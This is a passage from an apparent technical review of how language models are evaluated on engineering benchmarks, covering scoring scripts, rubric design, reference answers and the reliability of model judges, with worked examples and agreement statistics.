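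All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, ran newer ones on 92 of the tasks, after dropping nine that needed closed-source software. They tested each model first on text alone and then with the ability to write and execute code. These are average scores:

| Model | 92 tasks, text only | 92 tasks, with code | 45 MATLAB tasks, text only | 45 MATLAB tasks, with code |
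|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 56.9 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 55.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro's 53.2 and o4-mini's 49.9 are not directly comparable because the task sets differ. The nine dropped tasks probably include the five analog circuit tasks, since that field is missing from the newer results. Without those five, o4-mini's average would have been about 51.8. Running code raised all three models' scores on the MATLAB tasks by 7 to 10 points. This is to be expected, because some EngDesign tasks require computations that are impractical by hand, such as finding the length of the path that a particular planning algorithm would produce. Text-only scores on such tasks partly reflect the model's inability to run code.

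For the models of late 2026, the closest evidence comes from another benchmark. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *PhysDesignBench*, gave agents 26 tasks, mostly optical components and circuits, with simulators to try designs in. Their script begins with gates: checks on geometry, connections, fabrication rules and operating limits, about 50 of them for some circuits. A design that fails a gate gets 0, whatever its other merits. A design that clears the gates passes if it reaches at least 95% of every performance target. It also gets a score

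S = 1 / (1 + J/c),

where J is a quantity to be minimised and c is a reference value for the task. Matching the reference gives 0.5, and halving J gives 0.67.

GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed 5 of the 26 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest mean score, at 0.474, compared with 0.397 for Opus 5.5 and 0.395 for GPT-6.1 Sol. On the 16 open-ended tasks, all of GPT-6 Astra's designs were valid, but only two passed. The pass rate is the stricter measure, and the score can also reward qualities that no target covers, such as a smaller chip.

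Frontier-Eng, a set of 47 tasks published by Einsia, has no pass mark. Agents keep improving a solution within a fixed budget, and the main result is each model's average rank. GPT-5.4 leads with 3.54, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63. An average rank depends on which other models took part, so it can't be compared with ranks from a different group of models.

### Matching a structural model

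Some engineering tasks specify the object in advance, so a script can both run the response and compare it with a reference. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces StructureClaw-Bench, a benchmark of 150 scenarios in which an agent turns a request into a computer model of a structure and analyses it. Fifty scenarios are complete text requests, and 50 start from an image or a drawing file. The other 50 test how agents handle problems such as missing or contradictory information, where the right response may be to ask a question without running an analysis.

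The script first pairs every node, member and load in the agent's model with one in the reference model, and neither model may have any left unpaired. Nodes must lie within 5 cm of their reference positions, supports must be identical, and section properties and loads must agree within 5%. If these checks pass, the script compares displacements, reactions and member forces with stored results from the same solver. The tolerance is 1% for most values. A scenario that fails any check gets no credit. Qin and colleagues argue that a single missing or inconsistent piece can invalidate an otherwise plausible analysis.

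Each reference model for OpenSees, an open-source program, was solved at least twice, with the parts in a different order and a different solution algorithm. The results were stored only if the runs agreed and the forces balanced.

With specialist guidance on the type of structure, nine language models passed 82.9% of their attempts at the complete text requests. GLM-5.2 led with 97.3%, and MiniMax-M3 came last with 50.0%. With only generic guidance, the overall rate fell to 22.0%. Agents still produced a structural model in 87.0% of these attempts, but only 25.0% of attempts matched the reference. Of the 1,053 unsuccessful attempts, 838 first failed at the matching step.

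Some of those 838 models may have been sound. Suppose the reference for the 6 m beam has a node at each end and one member between them. An agent that adds a node at midspan to read the deflection there directly gets the same deflection of 10.55 mm. But only two of its three nodes match nodes in the reference, so the script rejects the model before checking the deflection.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge this, calling each reference a reproducible target and accepting that valid models may divide or idealise a structure differently. They suggest adding alternatives reviewed by engineers. Until someone does, the rise from 22.0% to 82.9% is hard to interpret, because the specialist guidance probably both led to better engineering and taught agents the conventions of the reference models.

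Even this benchmark uses a model, GLM-5.2, to judge whether an agent's wording meets certain conditions. Qin and colleagues have not calibrated its judgments against those of professional engineers. In the scenarios with faulty or missing information, agents most often failed first on these conditions. GLM-5.2 was also one of the agents tested, and it scored highest in these scenarios, 1.3 points ahead of Kimi-K2.6.

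### What the checks miss

A script tests only the limits that someone wrote down. In the tank task, the controller is supposed to respond effectively to disturbances, but none of the four limits covers them. A controller could pass and still let the temperature drift badly when the incoming liquid turns cold.

An unsafe design can pass in the same way. In another EngDesign task, as Guo and colleagues summarise it, the goal is to find the diameter of a steel shaft that twists by no more than 0.05 radians under a given torque. If a shaft 1 m long and 100 mm in diameter just meets this limit, and its shear stiffness is 80 GPa, the stress at its surface is 80 GPa × 0.05 × 0.05 m / 1 m = 200 MPa. Mild steel starts to deform permanently in shear at about 144 MPa, but a simulation that assumes elastic steel would still give a twist of 0.05 radians, and the shaft would pass. For a long, thin shaft,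 the twist limit would be stricter than the stress limit, so a shaft that passed would not deform permanently.

Guo and colleagues say that qualified engineers must validate any design by a language model before it is used in safety-critical work. Momeni and colleagues try to catch bad designs earlier by testing their scoring scripts on deliberately invalid submissions. These tests show whether a script enforces the limits its makers thought of, but they can't reveal a limit the makers forgot.

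Results also depend on the software. Qin and colleagues name the exact version of each of their three solvers and compare each solver's output only with stored results from the same solver. If a new release changed a displacement by more than 1%, a correct model would fail. Scores based on running time are even less stable because they vary between machines. The benchmark can also change. The EngDesign paper lists 67 tasks that need no licensed software, while Guo and colleagues' project page lists 53, so a score on that subset is hard to interpret without the list of tasks.

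Format rules can fail a design before any simulation starts. One analog task gives an automatic 0 if the circuit description has a full stop before the word "subckt", although many circuit simulators require one. In a related task, o4-mini wrote that it must leave out the full stop, but it then included one. Its circuit was also badly wrong, and a pass rate of zero doesn't show which fault made the design fail first.

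A correct answer can count as an error. In a control task, o4-mini had to give a controller as a fraction. It derived (17.96s + 17.04) / 3.3166s, then divided top and bottom by 3.3166 and answered (5.414s + 5.137) / s. The two fractions are equal apart from rounding, but Guo and colleagues list this among the model's failures because they say the division changes the controller's gain. It is unclear whether the script also deducted points, and the model may have got a second part of the task wrong. A script would accept both forms if it compared how the controllers behave, but would reject a correct answer if it compared their coefficients.

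## Writing a rubric and a reference answer

A script can test a controller or a structural model by running it, but it can't check the reasoning in response C this way, which wrongly treats the ends of the beam as clamped. To penalise that error, a benchmark's makers need a rubric and a judge that reads the derivation. They have to decide whether to ask for one grade or several, how many levels and how much weight to give each criterion, how to handle dangerous errors, and whether to show the judge a reference answer.

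### One grade or several

A single overall grade takes little work and lets a judge credit merits that nobody thought to list, but it doesn't show the reasons behind the score. Response C has the right answer and a false derivation, so a judge grading from 1 to 5 could reasonably give it a 2 or a 4. A model's average of 3.4 could come from bad arithmetic or from bad physics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, makes the same objection.

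Separate criteria solve this only if the judge assesses them separately. People who grade several qualities at once tend to let their impression of one influence their grades for the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites related effects in language models, and in its main runs the judge therefore sees one criterion at a time. A typical symptom of the halo effect is that scores on different criteria always rise and fall together.

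It is less clear that separate criteria make scores more accurate. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, had four language models score essays, summaries and short descriptions that people had already scored. They measured agreement with the human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Scoring each trait separately and combining the results beat a single overall grade in 11 of 16 combinations of judge and dataset, and a checklist beat it in 9. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, scoring traits separately raised agreement on one set of essays from 0.46 to 0.56 but lowered it on summaries from 0.33 to 0.09.

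Other essay studies are just as mixed. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models had more trouble than people giving an overall score. But in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), the best configuration reached an agreement of only 0.321 when scoring six traits at once. None of these texts is about engineering. For an engineering benchmark, the better reason to score each criterion separately is that readers can then see what went wrong.

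Hong and colleagues also tested their own method. It turns the rubric into a checklist with fixed wording for the whole task, makes the judge cite evidence from the text, and adjusts the result to match 200 human-scored examples. Agreement on the same essays rose to 0.71. A single grade with the same adjustment reached 0.54, so the human examples alone don't explain the gain.

### Levels, weights and deductions

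Yes/no criteria work well for facts, such as whether a response gives the deflection in a unit of length, but poorly for qualities that vary by degree. Under a yes/no criterion for arithmetic, response B would lose as many points for rounding early as for misplacing a decimal point.

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) graded long research reports on both two-level and three-level scales, using 2,593 criteria written by people. They measured how well judges agreed with human graders using macro F1, which averages accuracy-like scores over the categories. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was either met or not, and 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was a third option. Random guessing would get about 0.50 with two equally common categories and 0.33 with three, so much of the drop may come from the extra category. The three systems they tested ranked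 in the same order on both scales.

With more levels, a judge may avoid the middle ones, and with too many, some will hardly appear in the scores. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash chose the same level as people only 44% of the time on criteria with ordered levels, but it was within one level 87% of the time. *Autorubric* also warns that its data don't support yes/no criteria as a general default. Five levels seem to be about as many as judges can use. *PersistBench* (2026) compared scales of five to ten points on 30 samples, and its three judges agreed most often on the five-point scale, though they gave identical scores only 40% of the time. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found a modest gain in reliability from five-point scales and no consistent further gain from seven.

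The wording of the criteria matters at least as much. In the yes/no version of Sharma and colleagues' test, adding short examples to each criterion raised agreement by one to three points. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56.

Their criteria also carry weights from −5 to +5. If w is the weight of a criterion and m is 1, 0.5 or 0 for met, partly met or not met, the score is

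S = (sum of w × m over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

A criterion with a weight of 4 or 5 is mandatory, meaning a response that fails to meet it is fundamentally flawed. But the formula still adds all the criteria together, so it has the same weakness as partial credit for designs. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish. Reporting results on the mandatory criteria separately would show which of the two it is.

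A negative weight deducts points for a harmful error. Suppose a model treats the beam as clamped and answers 2.11 mm, a fifth of the true sag. An engineer who trusted that answer might approve a beam that is far too flexible. If the rubric has 10 positive points and the response earns 4 of them for units and tidy arithmetic, it scores 0.4. Adding a criterion "underestimates the deflection by more than half", with a weight of −4, lowers the score to 0.

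Unless a rubric deducts points for dangerous errors, a response may lose no more for one than for an omission. A deduction may count the same mistake twice, however, because the response may also be denied points for method. The rubric's makers may want this, but they should choose it deliberately. They also need to test the wording of negative criteria, because the judge has to answer "yes" when the response is bad.

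### Showing the judge a reference answer

A judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges wrote their own answers and used them as references. This made them better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but worse at grading when it was wrong. A benchmark that relies on such a judge will be least reliable on problems the judge can't solve, which are often the ones that separate the best models.

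A reference answer removes that limit but may not cover every correct answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators considered correct although the references did not cover them. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Among 624 answers, a yes/no judge given only the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. For a design question, the benchmark's makers should list the acceptable alternatives or state what any valid answer must satisfy.

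The reference may also be wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and measured how often judges still graded by the reference they were given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the given reference fell from 98.5% with correct references to 49.8% with false ones, because it often overrode the reference with what it knew. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Benchmark makers normally want a judge that follows the reference, but such a judge also carries the reference's errors into the scores.

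Instructions for using the reference can also cause grading errors. The judge prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), written for mathematics problems, says to compare only the final results and to ignore errors in the process and details such as units. On the beam problem, a judge that followed this prompt would accept both response C and an answer of 10.55 m.

### ERI's rubric and its model-written references

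ERI's scale runs from 1, for an incorrect or irrelevant answer, to 5, for an accurate and well-explained one. Naser and colleagues also published a table of expectations for each of seven task types at three levels of difficulty. An undergraduate calculation needs correct steps, correct units and a traceable path from inputs to result, and preferably a sanity check. A graduate calculation must also justify its method, state its assumptions and at least mention uncertainty. A professional one must justify conservative choices and be ready to support a recommendation. For troubleshooting, an undergraduate answer needs a plausible cause and a next step, while a professional one must put safety first and say when to stop work.

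Naser and colleagues describe a rubric layer that gives a separate score for each dimension. But in their study of seven models, each judge on the panel saw the question, the reference answer and the response, and returned one overall score with a brief justification. GPT-5's mean of 4.48 therefore doesn't show whether the model lost points for wrong numbers or for missing checks.

GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions and the reference answers, and GPT-5.1 rated the quality of a random tenth of them. No person verified the reference answers. Naser and colleagues recognise the risk of circularity but give four arguments for trusting the results.

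A faulty reference answer in ERI can change the ranking of models, because it penalises those that answer correctly and rewards those that make the same mistake. One defence of ERI is that it measures relative performance, so errors in the references affect all models equally and leave the ranking intact. This would be true if a faulty reference lowered every model's score by the same amount.

To see this with right/wrong scoring, let f be the share of items with faulty references. On those items, let r be the share that a model answers correctly and m the share on which it repeats the reference's mistake. If the judge follows the reference,

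reported accuracy = true accuracy − f(r − m).

The ranking stays correct if r − m is the same for every model, but a better model will usually have a higher r. Suppose 6 of 100 references are wrong. Model X answers 90 questions correctly, including the six with wrong references. Model Y answers 86 correctly but gets all six of those wrong, and five of its wrong answers match the reference. X's reported score is 84 and Y's is 91, so the weaker model ranks higher.

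Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others on multiple-choice questions. Scores were too high for models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same provider, and too low for stronger models. In ERI, GPT-5 is probably stronger than GPT-5 Mini, which would lower its score, but it comes from the same company, which would raise it.

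GPT-5's first place in ERI is fairly robust to faulty references, but the order in the middle of the table is not. In the worst case, one faulty reference lowers a correct answer's score from 5 to 1 and raises a rival's from 1 to 5, which shifts the gap between the two models by 8 points on that item. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.17, so at least 0.17/8 = 2.1% of the references would have to be faulty to erase its lead. Mistral 7B leads Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times its size, by only 0.06, so 0.75% would be enough. If each faulty reference instead shifts the scores by two points each way, the thresholds double to about 4.3% and 1.5%.

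They also argue that the model that wrote the references, the models under test and the judges share no training pipeline, so no single system wrote, answered and graded the questions. But GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 and one of the judges, GPT-4.1 Mini, all come from OpenAI. Anthropic and Mistral also each supplied a judge and a tested model.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

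Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so individually at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. This rises to 4.2% with a correlation of 0.36, the average measured for models of the same family, and to 3.3% with the 0.26 measured across families. In the actual tests, which used simple classifiers to read the models' internal states, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. A second type of classifier gave 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families, so it is uncertain which kind of pair shares more errors.

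The other two arguments in Naser and colleagues rest on agreement. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the items. Naser and colleagues reason that if one of those references were wrong, at least one of the three models would have given a different answer and lost points. This is reasonable for random errors, but it fails when the models share a misconception with GPT-5 Mini. ERI's makers warn that some questions on codes and design may rely on superseded material. If a reference cites an old edition of a code and all three models learned that edition, they will all score well.

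Finally, they looked for items on which these frontier models scored 3 or less, as the models would if they were right and the reference was wrong. Only 1.7% of items met this condition. Naser and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound on faulty references, but it isn't one, because the condition misses faulty details that cost only one point and errors that the frontier models share with the reference, which earn them high scores. Some of the flagged items may also have sound references and just be difficult. Small models outscored the frontier models on fewer than 0.1% of items, which suggests that few references contain mistakes that only weak models make.

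The makers plan to have experts check a sample of the references against engineering codes and standards, and to include a small human-verified "gold" subset in the next version. If experts checked even 300 randomly chosen references and found no errors, the true error rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. That is less than half the rate needed to overturn GPT-5's lead in the worst case.

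### TPS-CalcBench: the number and the reasoning

Zheng and colleagues took their problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flow and put much more work into checking them. Automatic filters and expert reviewers cut 4,560 candidates to 420. To be kept, a problem had to be solvable from the data in the question and have a single confirmed answer. Of the 420 problems, 170 need one step, 120 need several, 80 combine different areas of physics, and 50 need iteration or coupled equations.

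The outcome score depends on the relative error. An answer within 1% of the reference scores 1.0, one that is 1% to 10% off scores 0.7, one that is 10% to 50% off scores 0.3, and anything worse scores 0. A wrong unit doesn't change this score, because the benchmark reports units separately.

A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scores the reasoning 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight criteria, which are modelled on the checks a senior engineer would make on a junior colleague's work. The weighted total runs from 0 to 100. The judge receives the problem, the reference solution and the response. One expert independently scored 62 items to calibrate the judge. The table gives the weights and compares the expert's scores with the judge's. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.

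| Criterion | Weight | Kappa | Judge minus expert, 0–2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | 20 | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| Parameter identification | 15 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Unit consistency | 15 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Calculation accuracy | 15 | 0.71 | +0.08 |
| Physical plausibility | 10 | 0.68 | +0.11 |
| Assumptions justified | 5 | 0.72 | +0.06 |
| Interpretation of the result | 10 | 0.74 | +0.09 |
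| Clear presentation | 10 | 0.76 | +0.04 |

The judge was least reliable, and most lenient, on whether a result was physically plausible. The expert and the judge ranked six models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94, the value that swapping two adjacent models would give. Zheng and colleagues give the rubric scores an uncertainty of 3 to 5 points, which is larger than the gap of about two points between the models in third to fifth place.

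The paper mentions 13 models but ranks 12, with rubric scores from about 13 to 88. Six of them also have published scores on a larger set of 810 items, some of which had not passed the final checks. The outcome scores below come from applying the band scores to the published percentages.

| Model | Answers within 1% (%) | Outcome score (0–100) | Rubric, 420 items (rank) | Rubric, 810 items (rank) |
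|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9 | 75.1 | 87.9 (1) | 84.2 (1) |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.1 | 70.6 | 82.2 (2) | 75.6 (4) |
| GLM-5 | 47.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 (3) | 78.4 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9 | 63.3 | 77.8 (5) | 74.6 (6) |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.6 | 58.7 | 75.3 (7) | 70.1 (8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8 | 26.8 | 42.2 (10) | 37.8 (10) |

GPT-5.1 scores higher than GLM-5 on exact answers and on the rubric, but lower when near misses earn credit. This is partly due to missing data. An item without a valid answer counts as wrong in the outcome score but is left out of the rubric average, and the judge returned usable scores for about four fifths of GPT-5.1's answers, compared with all of GLM-5's.

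Every score was lower on the larger set, by 1.6 points for GLM-5 and by 6.6 for GPT-5.1, which changed their order. This is direct evidence that flawed items don't affect all models equally. But the comparison is imperfect because the two sets also contain different questions, and many of the flaws were missing or garbled data rather than wrong references.

One item shows why the makers wanted a second score. It asks for a proof that, at very high speeds, the pressure, lift and drag coefficients no longer depend on the Mach number. GPT-5.2 reached the required conclusion with a simplified theory that holds only for moderately supersonic flow. It would have passed a check of the conclusion alone, but it scored 20 out of 100 on the rubric. GLM-5 used the right theory and scored 100. Under the published weights, a wrong formula alone would lose only 20 points, so the judge must have marked GPT-5.2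 down on most of the other criteria too. That could be a halo effect, or a fair judgment that little else in the proof has value once the theory is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues also report that, depending on the model, 9.5% to 14.3% of items had an answer within 10% of the reference but a rubric score below 70. They interpret these as right answers with physically unjustified reasoning. But a solution whose only fault is the wrong formula scores 80, so it is not counted. A sound but terse solution can be counted, because it scores 67.5 if it loses all the points for assumptions, interpretation and presentation and half the points for units. Counting the accurate answers that scored 0 for formula selection would measure the problem more directly.

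Some criteria reward things the question didn't ask for. When Zheng and colleagues added to the prompt a seven-step protocol that closely followed the rubric, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 7.2 points. Its score for justifying assumptions rose from 0.92 to 1.61 out of 2, while its score for formula selection rose only from 1.62 to 1.64. The model had mostly learned what the rubric rewarded. Benchmark makers who want stated assumptions or a plausibility check should ask for them in the question.

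### The beam on a ten-point rubric

For the beam, a simple rubric could give 4 points for a method that fits the supports, 2 for units, 2 for arithmetic and 2 for checking the result, for example against a deflection limit or a second calculation. The arithmetic earns 2 points if the result is within 1% of the reference value and 1 point if it is within 5%. In this example, all three responses use consistent units and none includes a check.

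| Criterion | Points | A: 10.5 mm | B: 10.4 mm | C: 10.55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Units | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Check | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Response C, the only one that a plain string match accepts, now comes last. The outcome bands of TPS-CalcBench would score A and C at 1.0 and B at 0.7. Its rubric would also rank C last, with 80 points if the judge deducted only for the formula, compared with 92.5 for B and 100 for A. But 80 is above the threshold of 70, so C would still count as a right answer with good reasoning.

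Whether C comes last depends on the weights. B loses half the arithmetic points and C loses all the method points, so B stays ahead of C only if method is worth more than half as much as arithmetic. With 1 point for method and 5 for arithmetic, C would score 7 and B 5.5.

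## Testing whether a judge can be trusted

The ten-point rubric puts response C last only if the judge notices that the beam isn't clamped. If the judge overlooks this, it awards C the four points for method, and C ties with A at 8. A handful of tests before the real grading starts can show how often a judge makes such mistakes.

### A test procedure

The easiest test is to have the judge grade two answers whose correct scores are already known. A blank answer should get 0, and the reference answer, submitted as though a model had written it, should get close to full marks. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, calls these answers anchors because they fix the ends of the scale. A judge that gets either one wrong isn't ready for use. Passing proves little, though, because nearly any judge can tell a blank answer from the reference answer.

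The tester then has the judge grade the same answers again, perhaps three times, with the same settings. Any differences between the runs are noise. A second judge, preferably from another company, then grades the same answers with the same prompt. If its average score differs from the first judge's, the scores depend on the choice of judge, and if it ranks the tested models differently, the ranking does too.

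Experts have to grade a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's scores, because repeating and swapping don't show whether the judge's grades are right. Each answer needs at least two experts, since a judge can't be expected to agree with experts more closely than the experts agree with each other.

Even a good expert sample can contain almost none of the errors that matter most. Gull and colleagues had experts label 300 EngTrace responses, in which 178 wrong steps led to a correct final answer. Of those steps, 175 were calculation errors, and the other three are far too few to show whether a judge would notice a wrong principle. A tester can address this by planting errors, which means taking a sound response, writing one known error into it, and having the judge grade both versions. The judge must grade the original too, because a judge that objected to everything would catch every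 planted error. Response C could serve as a planted error.

### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same grade. It is hard to interpret because chance alone can make it high. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade, then

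κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Rank correlation measures how similarly two graders order the answers, even if the grades themselves differ. Spearman's version replaces each grade with its rank and calculates the ordinary correlation between the ranks.

The intraclass correlation ICC(2,1) is stricter, because it also counts a constant difference between graders as disagreement. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers, for a single grading by one judge. With n answers and k judges,

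ICC(2,1) = (M_A − M_E) / (M_A + (k − 1)M_E + k(M_J − M_E)/n).

M_A, the mean square for answers, is k times the sum of squared differences between each answer's average and the overall average, divided by n − 1. M_J is the same quantity for judges, with n and k exchanged. M_E is the mean square of the remaining variation.

In this invented example, two graders score six answers from 1 to 5.

| Case | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Agreement | Kappa | Rank correlation | ICC(2,1) |
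|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 0% | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Two disagreements, varied answers | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 1, 3, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 67% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two disagreements, similar answers | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 67% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

With a constant offset, the graders never give the same grade but rank the answers identically. The mean squares are M_A = 2.93, M_J = 3 and M_E = 0, so the ICC is 2.93/(2.93 + 1) = 0.75. A reader can use such a judge to rank answers, but not to compare its scores with another judge's.

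Plain kappa understates agreement here because it penalises a 4 against a 5 as much as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa, which Hong and colleagues used for their essays, penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. It would raise the score from −0.20 to 0.71.

The other two cases contain the same disagreements, one point up on the second answer and one point down on the fifth. But the ICC falls from 0.86 to 0.29, because the answers in the last case are so similar that a one-point disagreement is as large as any difference between them. A low ICC can therefore mean either noisy judges or answers of nearly equal quality, and you can only tell which by also looking at the size of the disagreements.

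A related weakness of kappa is that it can be low despite high agreement when nearly every grade is the same. The three experts who reviewed EngTrace's electrical templates all agreed on 27 of 30. But only 5 of their 90 decisions were rejections, so chance would produce very high agreement, and a version of kappa for several graders is only 0.365. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided grades, is 0.926 for the same decisions.

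Matching averages are weak evidence that a judge can be trusted, because the judge and human raters can still disagree on individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and human raters to score, from 0 to 2, a chatbot's answers to students' questions about university policy. On whether the answers stuck to the source text, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.67 and the humans 1.63, but they often gave different scores to the same answer, and the weighted kappa was 0.40. On correctness, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.44 and the humans 1.24, with a kappa of 0.14.

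Judges can also agree and be wrong. Gull and colleagues had a panel of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the individual steps of worked solutions. Excluding one older model's responses, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the wrong steps it assessed. Two judges that each accept at least 90% of the same set of wrong steps must agree on at least 80% of them. That agreement rate would look respectable in a paper, even though almost all of it would come from shared mistakes.

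### ERI's three judges

Naser and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3 grade every response in their study, 115,962 judgments in all. Rank correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.70 for Claude and Mistral to 0.80 for Claude and GPT. In every pair, the two judges' scores were within one point of each other on more than 85% of responses.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-5's average was 4.48, with a standard deviation of only 0.49, so a judge that gave every answer a 4 without reading it would be within one point of almost all GPT-5's scores. The correlations may also overstate how well the panel agrees, because they cover seven models of very different strength. Some of the agreement must come from all three judges scoring Llama 3.1 8B lower than GPT-5. The judges probably agree less on the answers of a single model.

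The judges differed in strictness. The overall mean score was 3.84. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored answers 0.41 points below that mean, GPT-4.1 Mini 0.12 above it and Mistral Small 3 0.29 above it. The strictest and most lenient judges were therefore 0.70 points apart, about four times GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had been the only judge, GPT-5 would have scored about 4.07, less than the 4.30 that DeepSeek V3.1 got from the full panel.

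Naser and colleagues report that the offsets were consistent across all seven models and that the ranking stayed the same whichever judge they used. Averaging the three judges' scores is therefore a reasonable way to rank models within ERI. It doesn't make an ERI score comparable with a score from another panel, even on the same five-point scale. It also doesn't show that the grades are right, because the study had no human graders and the judges all worked from the same model-written reference answers.

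### School exams with an answer key

Lin carried out the most thorough test of repeated grading and swapped judges. It used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, covering eight subjects, including physics, chemistry and mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, read the official exam papers once and extracted each question and its rubric. Lin counts the official answer, where one exists, as part of the rubric.

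Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. These six configurations also acted as judges. Each graded eight answer sheets (the six from the models, a blank one, and one with the official answers) three times, for a total of 8 × 6 × 3 × 24 = 3,456 grades.

The judges graded the anchor answers almost perfectly. All 432 grades for blank answers were 0. Grades for the official answers averaged 99.0% of full marks, and 285 of 288 were at least 90%. The other three were zeros, and in each case the same judge gave the same answer full marks on its other two attempts. Repeated grading would catch such one-off errors, which a single run would record as the score.

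On the models' own answers, 95.6% of the variance in scores came from which answer the judges were grading and 0.2% from which judge did it. Most of the rest came from particular judges being kinder or harsher to particular answers. The ICC was 0.922, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.815 to 0.966. (The 95.6% includes differences between questions. If every model fails one question and solves another, that counts as variance between answers although it doesn't separate the models.)

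More reasoning improved one model's exam answers but had little effect on how either model graded. Going from low to high effort raised Luna's exam score from 79.0% to 93.4% of full marks, while Sonnet 5's stayed flat. When the two models acted as judges, their average grades changed by only 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. Lin also had six configurations of the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 grade every sheet once. Their grades differed from the cheap judges' consensus by an average of 3.0 to 3.9 points per answer, which is no more than the cheap judges differed from each other.

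Higher effort did make judges more consistent. When Luna graded the same answer repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 8.0 points out of 100 at low effort and 3.8 at high effort. In an average over 100 questions, even the low-effort standard deviation would shrink to less than a point. Adding judges barely helped. The average reliability of a single grading was 0.923 in panels of two and 0.922 with all six. The main benefit of a second judge was protection against happening to pick a poor one.

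Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. With the full rubric, the ICC was 0.880. With only the official answer, it was 0.888, and scores rose slightly. When the official answer was removed as well, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 points out of 100. Reasoning effort also began to affect the grades. Without the official answer, Luna's grades differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 14.3 points at low effort and 11.4 at high effort.

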